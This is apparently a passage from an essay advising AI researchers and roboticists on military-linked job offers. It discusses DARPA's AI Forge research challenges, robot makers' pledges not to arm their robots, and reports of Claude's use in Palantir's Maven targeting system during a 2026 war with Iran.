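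Six short projects will hardly affect this either way. A researcher should instead imagine the large programme that AE Studio hopes will follow. A programme of that kind is already taking shape. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges that DARPA and the National Science Foundation published in June 2026, after AI companies and officials from military and intelligence agencies had agreed on them. University teams propose projects that address these challenges, with funding of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

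The challenges concern understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack. DARPA says industry neglects many such problems because they have no immediate commercial use. An extra researcher can do most good on safety research that companies wouldn't pay for, but here the researcher no longer chooses the problem. AE Studio has made a similar change on a smaller scale. Its AICRAFT programme set no limits on approach, whereas another of the company's government-funded programmes, which Vaiana describes, asks applicants to address one of six questions the company chose.

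### What robot makers promise

The start-up in offer C may have a policy on weapons, which the roboticist should read closely. In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree, published a letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans when possible. Figure, which makes humanoids, has gone further and promised to keep its robots out of all military work. By contrast, a San Francisco start-up called Foundation openly offers its humanoid to armed forces.

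The companies that signed the 2022 letter promised only not to arm robots, and said they did not object to the technology that governments already use to defend themselves. A company could keep that promise and still sell an army an unarmed robot that finds people for soldiers to shoot.

Promises are also hard to enforce after a sale. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle mounted on a robot dog. News reports identified the robot as a Unitree model, but Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military. The reports and the denial could both be true, because anyone can buy such a robot from a shop and attach a gun to it. The roboticist should ask whether the company's policy appears in customers' contracts, whether it covers scouting as well as shooting, and whether the company would cut off software updates to a customer who broke it. Even then, managers could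 drop the policy, as Google did in 2025 with its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

### Claude and the Maven system

Work done at a civilian lab can end up in military use. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude, its general-purpose model, to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, which took over much of the Maven work after Google's staff protested.

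Most of what followed is known only from press reports and the companies' statements. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's Maven system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon hadn't released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

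Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. There is no public evidence that Claude picked the school or misread a picture of it.

Even the undisputed part is relevant to offer A. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022 to build a helpful assistant was working for a military supplier two years later. If the chief executive can't find out what the model did in a particular attack, an engineer who trained it can't either. Anthropic's limits wouldn't have ruled out the reported use. That February it had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but a system that suggests targets for an officer to approve is neither.

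A lab can at least negotiate with the army, because the army needs the lab's servers or updates. The roboticist with offer D gives up that bargaining power by publishing.

### Offers C and D under each position

Someone who refuses work whose success they would regret should judge offer D by the funding call. If they would regret a future in which soldiers search houses, they should decline, and probably change topic too, since they would publish the same method under a civilian grant. They can accept offer C if they think the start-up's robot will give armies little that they couldn't already buy elsewhere. Nourbakhsh's argument about hands makes that less likely for a humanoid than for a robot vacuum cleaner.

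Someone who joins to improve the outcome should ask what they can change about offer D before signing. They could ask to spend part of the grant on getting injured people out, which helps a rescue team much more than a raiding party. If the funder says no, they have learned what it is paying for and should decline. At the start-up, they should try to get a weapons ban into the first sales contracts, because adding one later would mean turning away customers the company has come to depend on.

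People who think success would be good will disagree about defence itself. Those who agree with Bryson can accept offer D without pretending that it is about earthquakes, as long as they would still be glad the robot existed once other armies had it. Offer C is easier for them. Those who mainly want robots to take over dull or dangerous work would also want a weapons ban, since people who are afraid of humanoids won't let one into their homes.

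Someone who refuses on grounds of conscience should decline offer D if they are a pacifist or object to what this particular military does. They should do so publicly if they want the refusal to count as testimony in Kuipers's sense. They can take offer C from a company that keeps its robots out of war. If the company later starts selling to an army, they should leave, even if the robots are unarmed.
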